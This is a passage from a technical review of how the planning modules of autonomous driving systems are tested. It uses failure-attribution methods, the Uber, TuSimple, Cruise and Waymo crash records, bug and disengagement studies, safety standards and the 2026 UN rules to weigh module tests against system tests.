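Two acceptable outputs can also cause a collision together. For example, perception might report a parked car 0.3 metres too far to the right. The car is 2 metres wide, so the outlines still overlap by 74%, well within the threshold. The planner passes the reported position with 0.2 metres to spare, which is also acceptable because MoDitector only requires that the plan avoid a collision. The self-driving car then hits the parked one, and the rule attributes the collision to neither module. If a contract between the modules allowed perception errors of up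 to 0.3 metres, the planner would be at fault for leaving only 0.2.

With a half-second window, the rule can attribute a failure to the wrong module. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that small errors early in the chain of modules may only become visible later. For example, the brakes might respond late at the start of a stop and then work normally. If the plan already needed all the available braking, every later plan will run into the obstacle. By the last half second, control is following the plan accurately, so the rule attributes the failure to the planner alone.

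The researchers checked their rule by rerunning the collision scenarios with the blamed module's output corrected. This prevented 89% of the collisions blamed on perception and 89% of those blamed on prediction. For planning and control, the correction was to brake immediately, which prevented all the collisions. Immediate braking can prevent a collision whichever module caused it, so these results are weak evidence that the rule blamed the right module. Replacing the planner's output with a normal plan from another planner would have been a better check.

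### Rerunning a crash to find its cause

Another way to find the cause of a crash is to change something and rerun it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a method that does this in simulation by changing software and physical parameters. A change that prevents the accident points to a possible cause.

This approach does not need a threshold for each module's error. It could also explain the collision with the parked car. Correcting the reported position would prevent the crash in one rerun, and widening the planner's safety margin would prevent it in another. The engineer would have two possible repairs, but would still have to decide which module to change. A safety margin might be easier to adjust than a detector, even if the detector made the original error.

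MoDitector argues for its own method partly on the grounds that the method needs only one run of each scenario. One simulation in its experiments took 173 seconds, so trying 20 changes ten times each would take more than nine hours. The repetitions matter because some collisions do not recur even when nothing has changed, as Huai and colleagues found.

ROCAS also needs a scenario that a simulator can reproduce. After a crash on the road, the engineer may have only the recording. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* therefore ranks possible causes from recordings of incidents, without rerunning the incidents. This avoids the work of rebuilding the scenario, but the method can't test whether a repair would prevent the crash.

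### Systems without a separate planner

An end-to-end system has no separate planner, so it is much harder to tell whether a failure came from planning. To test how the network responds to a stopped car, an engineer has to supply images of the car. If the network then drives into the car, the test does not show whether the network failed to recognise the car or recognised it and chose a bad response.

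Many end-to-end systems still output a trajectory, which is the dominant form of output in research according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. This keeps part of the benefit of testing a planner, because a tester can check the trajectory for collisions and discomfort without knowing how the network produced it. Steering and pedal commands are harder to judge because their effect depends on the state of the car. At a fixed steering angle, sideways acceleration grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a command that suits a slow turn could be dangerous on a motorway.

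Checking only the trajectory can still miss the cause of a failure if the network also outputs control commands. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) describes such a system. In one configuration, 42 routes ended with the car blocked. On 26 of them, the brake output held the car still while the planned trajectory called for it to move, usually at 2 to 3.5 metres per second.

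Releasing the brake in such cases reduced the number of blocked routes from 41 to 24 out of 216, but collisions with vehicles rose from 0.44 to 0.62 per route. The brake output may therefore have sometimes been right. In a modular system, an engineer could check the detected objects for a reason to wait.

Some end-to-end systems provide this kind of information. UniAD reports objects as well as a trajectory, so Look could run rule-based planners on its perception. On recorded drives from nuScenes, one of these planners produced plans that were on average 0.74 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.95 metres for UniAD's own planner. Its plans also led to fewer collisions, 0.14% against 0.53%. Planners can therefore sometimes be tested separately even when a system is trained end to end, but only if the network produces an output that another planner can use.

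*CaRL* trained one model to do both planning and control in nuPlan, where the model still received the true positions of other road users. Combining the two modules has the advantage that no separate controller can follow a plan badly, but it also leaves no planned trajectory to compare with the driven one, so an engineer can't tell a poor decision from poor execution.

The van experiments show that testing an end-to-end system's trajectories may reveal little about why it failed. Huang and colleagues trained LTF further on 2,667 samples from local roads. On a separate recorded drive, its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88 metres, and checks of its responses to altered images found no problem. In closed loop, however, the retrained model drifted to the right on a straight road, and the safety driver had to take over on both trips.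 The original model had completed all five of its trips. Since the controller and the van were the same, the retraining was almost certainly the cause, but the trips did not show whether the new model misjudged the lane's position or chose a bad path within it.

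## What crashes, recalls and bug records show

After a crash on a public road, investigators work from the car's recordings, but the public often has only the company's account. Public documents on four incidents between 2018 and 2023 are detailed enough to trace the failure at least part of the way through the driving system.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her:

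| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | Continue |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path | Continue |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | Continue |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Continue |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | Continue |
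| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow down gently |

The software needed an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified a woman walking across the road, it treated her as a new object with no known movement. If a classification lasted, the software assumed a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

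Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner's input showed nothing in the car's path, so continuing was the right plan for that input. Its next plan, to steer around a stationary object, was also reasonable. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the object was fully in the car's path and the car no longer had room to steer around it.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the safety operator was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision.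 Hard braking could no longer prevent it, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

The car could have stopped in time if its software had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software reclassified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the crash.

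A planner test with perfect perception would probably have missed this failure, because the planner's input would have shown a pedestrian moving steadily. Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its automatic emergency braking would have done if Uber hadn't switched it off during self-driving. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. But this simulation also assumed ideal sensors, so it couldn't show whether the real ones would have recognised her in time.

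A planner test could have exposed the one-second delay if an engineer had made a pedestrian appear 1.2 seconds ahead of the car. The test's pass/fail check would have had to measure the impact speed, because a rule that allows unavoidable collisions would have allowed this one. Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 50 to 55 km/h, because its braking could build up only slowly. Also raising the limit on this build-up from 5 to 20, as Uber later did, would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h.

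Uber also removed the delay, kept each object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

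### TuSimple's outdated command

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck with a safety driver turned sharply left on a motorway in Arizona and hit a concrete barrier. According to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*, the driver tried to steer against the turn. Nobody was injured.

Heavy Duty Trucking reported that TuSimple told the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the crew had tried to engage the driving system before its computer was ready. The Wall Street Journal obtained a more detailed internal report. According to The Drive's summary of the Journal's article, the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and the system should have erased long before. At 25 metres per second, a truck covers 3.75 kilometres in that time.

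The public accounts don't describe the planner's input or say whether the planner was running. The old command may have been correct when the system issued it, so a test of the planner could have passed. An engineer could have exposed the fault by sending an old command to the program that receives commands and checking whether it was rejected. That test also isolates a module, but not the planner, and it requires an input that should never occur in normal driving. A system test could have exposed the fault too, but only if it included restarting the software and engaging it too early.

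The evidence for this case is weaker than for the Uber crash. TuSimple publicly blamed human error, and the explanation about the old command comes from press accounts of an internal document. TuSimple (2023) announced that the federal truck safety agency had closed its investigation without penalties, and that NHTSA had not opened one.

### Cruise's bus and Waymo's towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise told NHTSA in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the software had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear section would move with it. The planner therefore apparently received a prediction that the bus would continue forwards,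 and the car began braking too late.

In a planner test with perfect perception, the front section of the bus never disappears, so this sequence can't occur. An engineer could give the planner the wrong prediction by hand, but late braking would then be a reasonable response to the input. A test of prediction alone could have exposed the fault if someone had thought to show both sections of a bus, hide the front one, and make the bus slow down close to the car within a few seconds. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks before the collision, and it updated all 300 affected systems two days afterward.

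Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) also describes a vehicle moving in an unusual way. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of the pickup in the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

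Waymo reported that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed pickup that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. It did not describe the predicted path or the resulting plan. If a planner test includes prediction, an engineer can supply the pickup's correct position and speed and check whether the software predicts the wrong path. If the engineer supplies the pickup's true future path instead, the test skips prediction and cannot expose the fault.

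The second collision suggests that the failure was repeatable, so a recording from the first car could have helped test a repair. Waymo began updating the 444 affected vehicles nine days later.

### Why recall filings rarely name the module

The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo entered "NR", meaning "not reported", in its recall over the towed pickup. Cruise did the same in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the bus collision, even though the attached report described the wrong prediction in detail.

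Other filings are even less useful for identifying a module. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on that collision lists both the driving software and the map as affected components, and again gives no cause. A November 2023 *Equipment Recall Report* from Cruise names a "collision detection subsystem" in 950 systems, a label that could cover parts of perception, prediction or planning.

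In an earlier filing, Cruise wrote that a "planner feature" had detected the risk of a front-end collision with a speeding vehicle, and the car stopped. Cruise argued that stopping was the less dangerous of two options, so it mentioned the planner without admitting that the planner was at fault. Companies write these accounts themselves, and outsiders usually lack the recordings needed to check them.

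### Bugs in Apollo and Autoware

Open-source projects publish their repairs, so researchers can see which part of the code the developers changed. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware from before mid-July 2019. They searched accepted code changes for words such as "fix" and "error", and two researchers classified each bug independently:

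| Component | Apollo | Autoware | Share of all bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 93 | 42 | 27% |
| Perception | 30 | 53 | 17% |
| Localisation | 10 | 47 | 11% |
| Prediction | 7 | 1 | 2% |
| Control | 4 | 0 | 1% |
| Everything else, including maps, tools and documentation | 99 | 113 | 42% |

Planning had the most bugs overall, but only because of Apollo. In Autoware, perception and localisation each had more bugs than planning. Planning's share was larger among the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, for example by causing wrong speeds or poor lane positioning. It accounted for 90 of these, or 64%.

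Bug records provide good evidence for testing planners on their own. Many of the recorded bugs were mistakes in the planner's code, and a test with correct inputs can expose such mistakes. One Apollo bug involved a check on whether the car was below the speed limit for a U-turn, and an engineer can test that check without a camera or a real car.

Developers can fix a problem in a different component from the one that caused it. If they change a planner to cope better with perception errors, for example, the study would count that as a planning bug. Garcia and colleagues also point out that developers probably concentrate on planning because it makes the major driving decisions, and closer attention may uncover more bugs. Only five of the 499 reports explicitly described a safety or security problem, so the counts are weak evidence of which bugs cause crashes.

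The four control bugs are weak evidence that control is reliable, since a code repository doesn't record slow brakes on a particular car. Tang and colleagues report a different pattern in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software, where 31% of 235 bugs involved the interface with different car models, compared with 26% for planning and control combined.

According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, failures often concentrate in the planning module. Its source appears to be the study by Garcia and colleagues, since both give an average of 104 changed lines per repair, so this does not seem to be independent evidence. Garcia and colleagues counted bugs in code, not failures on the road.

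### Why safety drivers take over

A disengagement occurs when a car leaves self-driving mode unexpectedly, usually because the safety driver takes over. California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report these events every year. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, collected 159,840 of these reports. Their main analysis used only 5,731, partly because about 147,000 came from two companies and varied too little to be useful.

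Boggs and colleagues found that the system was more likely than the driver to initiate disengagements attributed to planning, or to hardware and software. But they had no separate categories for localisation or prediction. If a wrong position estimate led to a bad plan, the disengagement had to go under another heading, such as planning. Their figure for planning therefore does not measure faults in the planner alone.

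In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) studied the 2022 and 2023 California reports, using separate categories for localisation and prediction. Companies had given distinct descriptions in only 4% of these reports, and the state had not supplied standard categories for causes.

A smaller study had much better data. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a van with a modified version of Autoware for 236 kilometres near Munich. They recorded the main inputs and outputs of each module, and an expert reviewed all 30 disengagements afterwards. The two studies divided the causes as follows:

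| Cause | Khan and colleagues | Seegert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% | No separate category |
| Planning | 21% | 27% |
| Perception | 17% | 40% |
| Control | 11% | 0% |
| Localisation | 9% | 3% |
| Hardware or general system faults | 17% | 10% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 1% | 20% |

In the California data, whether planning or perception accounts for more disengagements depends on which of them includes prediction. Planning accounts for 45% and perception for 17% if prediction counts as part of planning, as in the survey by Tang and colleagues. If it counts as part of perception, as in Autoware's design, the shares are 21% for planning and 41% for perception. The Cruise and Waymo collisions would change category in the same way.

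Engineers can also use the van's recordings to estimate what a planner test with perfect perception might have found. Six of the 30 disengagements were unnecessary interventions by the safety driver. Of the other 24, six occurred because the planner did not plan a path around vehicles parked in the van's lane. An engineer could reproduce that problem without a real car by giving the planner correct inputs.

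The expert also blamed the planner in two cases where it did not allow for road users hidden from view. In one, the van was turning left when an oncoming vehicle appeared from behind a bus. A test with perfect perception would not have revealed this weakness, because the planner would have received the vehicle's position from the start. A tester would have to leave hidden vehicles out of the planner's input, as TIER IV's simulator does by default.

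The remaining 16 disengagements came from perception, localisation and hardware. In eight of them, perception lost an object it had been tracking. One of these objects was a bus directly ahead, and the planner commanded the van to accelerate into the space the bus still occupied. The expert attributed this to perception, but a planner that kept the bus in memory for longer might have waited. By this count, testing the planner with perfect inputs could have exposed about a quarter of the genuine problems. The figure comes from one route and one prototype, so it may be very different for another system.

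### Failures that leave no record

Crash reports and recalls cover failures that ended badly enough for someone to report them. If perception loses a pedestrian for a second and the pedestrian happens to step back, there may be no record. Disengagement reports include some near misses, but once the driver intervenes, no one can see what the car would have done. In the California data, people initiated 86% of disengagements, some only as a precaution.

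A list of crashes can leave out the planner's contribution. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's summary does not show whether any of the test cars had braked for an object that wasn't there, the kind of false alarm Uber's one-second delay was supposed to suppress.

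Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The published record does not show how often the software lost track of those pedestrians' movements without hitting anyone.

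## What engineers and safety standards ask of module tests

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have to decide how much of the safety evidence can come from tests of single modules. In a survey published in December 2025, Liao and colleagues questioned 100 researchers and engineers who test driving systems. Eighty worked on modular systems, and 60 of those (75%) ran module tests. Within that group, 42 (70%) tested perception, 39 (65%) tested planning and 16 (27%) tested control.

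The gap between planning and perception is much smaller here than in the published research that Tang and colleagues reviewed. The survey also found that 39 of the 60 module testers ran no system tests themselves. Their colleagues may have run some, but these testers depend on someone else to find out how their module's errors affect the car.

### What testers find difficult

Liao and colleagues asked follow-up questions about the weaknesses of current methods. The most common complaint, in 59% of the answers, was that tests don't include enough rare and extreme situations. About half cited differences between simulation and real driving, and 30% cited a need for better criteria for judging the results.

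Some respondents commented on the choice between module tests and system tests. One wrote that open-loop tests make it hard to measure how a perception error affects later modules. Another found it easy to get a result from a system test but hard to find which part had gone wrong. Several people who tested control wanted more accurate models of how the vehicle moves. Nobody who tested control fully agreed that current methods met their requirements, although 63% gave a positive rating.

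The survey is better evidence about researchers than about industry. Liao and colleagues emailed 5,200 people, mostly contributors to related projects on the software site GitHub, and received 206 responses. They kept 90 of these and added 10 from a pilot among their own contacts. Of these 100 people, 59 worked at research institutes. Only a quarter of the module testers, or about 15 people, came from industry, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. The researchers acknowledge that people working on confidential systems may be under-represented.

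The types of planner reported in the survey also suggest that the respondents work close to research. About 40% of those who tested planning worked with deep learning, and a similar share worked with other machine learning. Only about 13% reported rule-based planners or state machines, although Autoware's default planner is rule-based. The follow-up figures are uncertain too, because the percentages fit a total of 73 answers, while the method description mentions 27 participants.

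### Where module results fit in the standards

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and software, covers hazards caused by faults. Engineers derive requirements for each part from safety goals for the vehicle, then test in the opposite direction, from software units to integrated systems to the whole vehicle. A planner test can show that the planner meets its own requirements, but Klamann and Winner point out that the standard still requires final safety validation on the complete system. They compared the test methods the standard recommends and found that tests of communication between components start only when engineers integrate the components, and that tests with users in real conditions appear only for the whole vehicle.

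A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it is faulty. A detector may miss a vehicle against a low sun even though it works as its designers intended, and Uber's one-second braking delay was a deliberate design choice. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Engineers following it check sensing, the decision algorithm and actuation separately, and then check the integrated system, so a planner test supplies only one of these checks.

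*From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) describes the American standard UL 4600 as a safety evaluation for autonomous products that goes beyond traditional functional safety. The standard requires developers to make a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. They must also state the assumptions behind the argument.

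For a car that must stop for a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second, part of a safety case might look like this, using the error limits from the earlier braking example:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports the vehicle at least 50 metres away, to within 0.5 metres | Perception tests on labelled recordings | The recordings represent the roads, light and weather the car will meet |
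| The planner plans to stop at least 3.8 metres short of the reported position | Planner tests | Perception's errors stay within its limit |
| The car stops no more than 3.3 metres beyond the planned point | Track tests of control and brakes | The plan never requires braking harder than 3 metres per second squared |
| The car stops without touching the vehicle | System tests in simulation and on a track | The tests represent real driving well enough |

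The planner tests support only the second claim. They rely on an assumption that is also the perception team's claim, so a safety case reviewer can check whether the assumption and the claim agree. Without the assumption column, a reviewer could easily read "the planner passed 10,000 tests" as a claim about the whole car.

ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, brings together guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. None of these documents is itself a law, but regulators can refer to them.

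### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. There are two sets because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on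 Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU is likely to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon.

The other set is a Global Technical Regulation under an agreement that includes the United States. The regulation does not automatically become national law. Each country begins its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

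Both sets of rules require the driving system to be assessed as a whole. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the manufacturer's safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, with evidence that includes virtual, track and real-world tests. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) add that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer can therefore use module tests to support part of its safety case, but must explain why they are relevant.

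Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives more detail, quoting individual paragraphs of Regulation No. 185. Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it has an interest in stressing the coverage requirements. Going by its quotations, a manufacturer's tests must cover normal situations, critical ones that require prompt action, and failures such as the loss of a sensor. Assessors look at the combined coverage of the virtual, track and real-world tests. The manufacturer can measure coverage both by the scenarios it used and by the driving abilities the system demonstrated.

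A planner test with perfect inputs can add to the first measure for normal and critical traffic. It covers sensor failures only if the tester adds them to the input, and it doesn't show that the car can brake or change lanes. A draft document on how to interpret the rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), was still due for restructuring in mid-2026. Manufacturers therefore did not yet have settled guidance on what evidence authorities would accept.

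### How splitting the driving task reduces the number of tests

Some engineers would like to go further and approve modules separately, so that a complete car needs few or no system tests. Their main argument is that system tests have to cover a large number of combinations of conditions, even though many of those conditions affect only one or two modules.

Suppose engineers want to test braking for a stopped vehicle under six conditions:

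| Condition | Values to test | Modules affected |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the sun | 8 | Perception |
| Weather | 5 | Perception |
| Colour of the stopped vehicle | 6 | Perception |
| Distance to the stopped vehicle | 10 | Perception and planning |
| The car's speed | 10 | Planning and control |
| The car's load | 4 | Control |

Testing the whole system in every combination takes

8 × 5 × 6 × 10 × 10 × 4 = 96,000 tests

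Separate tests need only the conditions that affect each module:

Perception: 8 × 5 × 6 × 10 = 2,400

Planning: 10 × 10 = 100

Control: 10 × 4 = 40

The total is 2,540, or about one thirty-eighth as many. The planner doesn't need a separate test for each position of the sun, because the sun can affect it only through perception's output.

However, those 100 planner tests assume perfect perception. If the engineers repeat each one with 20 kinds of perception error, planning needs 2,000 tests. If they also test control with 10 levels of planned braking, control needs 400. The total rises to 4,800, which is still only a twentieth of 96,000, so most of the saving remains.

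The saving from testing modules separately also depends on how thorough the tests have to be. Engineers often settle for a smaller set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. The whole system then needs at least 100 tests, because distance and speed alone have 100 pairs. Even with perfect inputs, perception needs at least 80 tests, planning 100 and control 40, for a total of at least 220. Splitting the task could therefore more than double the number of tests, though it might still save money because a planner test needs no simulated sensors.

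### The condition behind the saving

The count is valid only if the engineers assign every condition to all the modules it affects, and if the modules' pass limits are compatible. The table doesn't meet the first requirement. Rain makes a stopped vehicle harder to detect, but it also makes the road slippery, so the table should also list weather under control.

Adding weather to the control tests is easy, but the modules' pass limits still have to be compatible. At 15 metres per second, the planner needs 37.5 metres to stop the car at its braking limit. Suppose perception passes if it first reports the vehicle at least 38 metres away, and control passes if the car stops no more than 2 metres too late. In heavy rain, perception first reports the vehicle at 39 metres and the car stops 2 metres too late. Perception, control and the planner all pass their tests, but the car needs 39.5 metres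 to stop and has only 39.

A system test in heavy rain would reveal the problem. A stricter perception limit of 39.5 metres plus some margin would also reveal it, but the perception team could set that limit only if it knew the control team's limit. If each module's limit allows for the worst result that neighbouring modules may produce, as in the margin rule, the engineers don't need to test every combination of rain, perception and braking.

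### Why system tests are still necessary

In 2021, Klamann and Winner examined what can go wrong when engineers divide a system into modules and test only the modules. They support modular approval as a goal, which makes their list of problems somewhat more credible. They started with a module that passes when it should not and worked backwards to the mistakes that could cause this. Several of their examples come from UNICAR*agil*, a German project that built a modular automated vehicle.

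One mistake is to leave out a function that the system needs. In the project's original design, the module that calculated the trajectory took the vehicle's position from a camera-based source, while the controller used an estimate based on satellite positioning, wheel motion and inertial sensors. Even when both modules worked as specified, the control error grew if the two estimates disagreed. The team had to add a function to correct the difference. Tests of the original planner or controller could not have revealed the omission, because the missing function belonged to neither module.

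Modules can also interpret the same message differently. The project had an inconsistent definition of the yaw angle, the direction in which the vehicle points. Suppose a planner measures this angle from east and a controller measures it from north. The planner sends a heading of zero to make the car drive east, but the controller steers it north. If each team writes its own test inputs, both modules pass every test.

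A third problem is that modules can interfere with each other through shared equipment. A minor function may send so much faulty data over a shared network that an important module can't get its messages through. Engineers who test the minor function alone may judge the fault harmless, because nothing safety-critical depends on its output.

The tests themselves can also contain mistakes, for instance when the artificial inputs don't match what the other modules send. Klamann and Winner propose rules for avoiding such errors during development, but don't consider their findings sufficient to approve modules without system tests.

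Some of these problems take more system testing to find than others. A single short drive would probably reveal the confusion over angles, because the car would turn the wrong way almost immediately. The disagreement between position estimates is harder to find because it appears only when the estimates drift apart. Module tests can therefore replace many repetitive system tests, and engineers can use the remaining ones to look for faults between modules and check the limits assumed in the module tests.

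### What to renew after an update

The strongest practical reason for modular approval is that driving systems keep changing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road, and that software changes can require new evidence. No company could repeat that much driving for every release. According to TU Darmstadt, manufacturers must repeat the whole test process for each vehicle configuration even for simpler functions such as automatic emergency braking, because approval applies to the vehicle. Klamann and Winner expect modular approval to reduce this work after updates and for new variants.

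How much planner evidence survives depends on what the tests assumed about the module that changed:

| Change | Planner evidence that remains valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New detector, errors within the agreed limits | Tests with correct inputs, and tests that cover errors up to the limits | Proof that the limits hold, tests based on the old detector's recordings or error model, and some system tests |
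| New detector, errors beyond the limits | Tests with correct inputs | All of the above, plus the planner's safety margins and its tests with perception errors |
| New controller or brakes, tracking error within the agreed limits | Tests of single plans, and closed-loop tests that cover errors up to the limits | Proof that the limits hold, closed-loop tests that used the old vehicle model, and some system tests |
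| New controller or brakes, tracking error beyond the limits | Tests of decisions that don't depend on clearance | All of the above, plus every test that checks clearance |
| Different message format or meaning | Tests of the planner's internal calculations | Tests of the interface in both directions, and system tests |

Engineers can sometimes renew test evidence without running the planner again. Suppose a company puts the same driving system into a heavier van whose brakes respond after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2. At 15 metres per second, the van covers 4.5 metres during the delay instead of 3. With the same limits for perception and tracking, the plan now has to leave 5.3 metres of clearance instead of 3.8. If the engineers saved the plans from their earlier tests, they can check them against the new figure in minutes. Any plan that left between 3.8 and 5.3 metres passed before but now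 fails.

This shortcut works only for tests of a single plan. Engineers have to run closed-loop tests again with a model of the van.

A better perception module can also make old planner evidence incomplete. If a new detector reports vehicles up to 120 metres away instead of 80, the planner receives distant objects it never had to handle before. Their estimated speeds may be less accurate, and some of the objects may not exist. A planner that never braked needlessly with the old detector might do so with the new one, even if the new detector is more accurate at every distance the old one covered. The agreed limits therefore need to cover what perception may report at long range as well as what it must not miss nearby.

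Engineers can assess later updates more easily if they record more than a test's final result. RoboticLab's *Validation of Control & Planning*, a teaching page, describes tests of a self-driving shuttle at a university in Estonia. The engineers rerun the same scenarios when they change the settings of the planner or controller. They log the true scene, perception's output, the vehicle commands and the resulting motion, which lets them tell a sensing delay from a slow controller. After an update, engineers can use such a log to see which of the planner's assumptions has changed and by how much.

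An assumption can also stop being true without any software update. Suppose a planner is tested on the assumption that perception loses a vehicle for at most 0.3 seconds. The company then expands its service to a port, where the unchanged detector often loses low, empty trailers for a second. The planner still passes its tests, but the results no longer support the safety case for cars driving there. Under the new UN rules, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service. If they compare the monitoring data with the limits used in the planner tests, they can find such a mismatch before it causes a crash.
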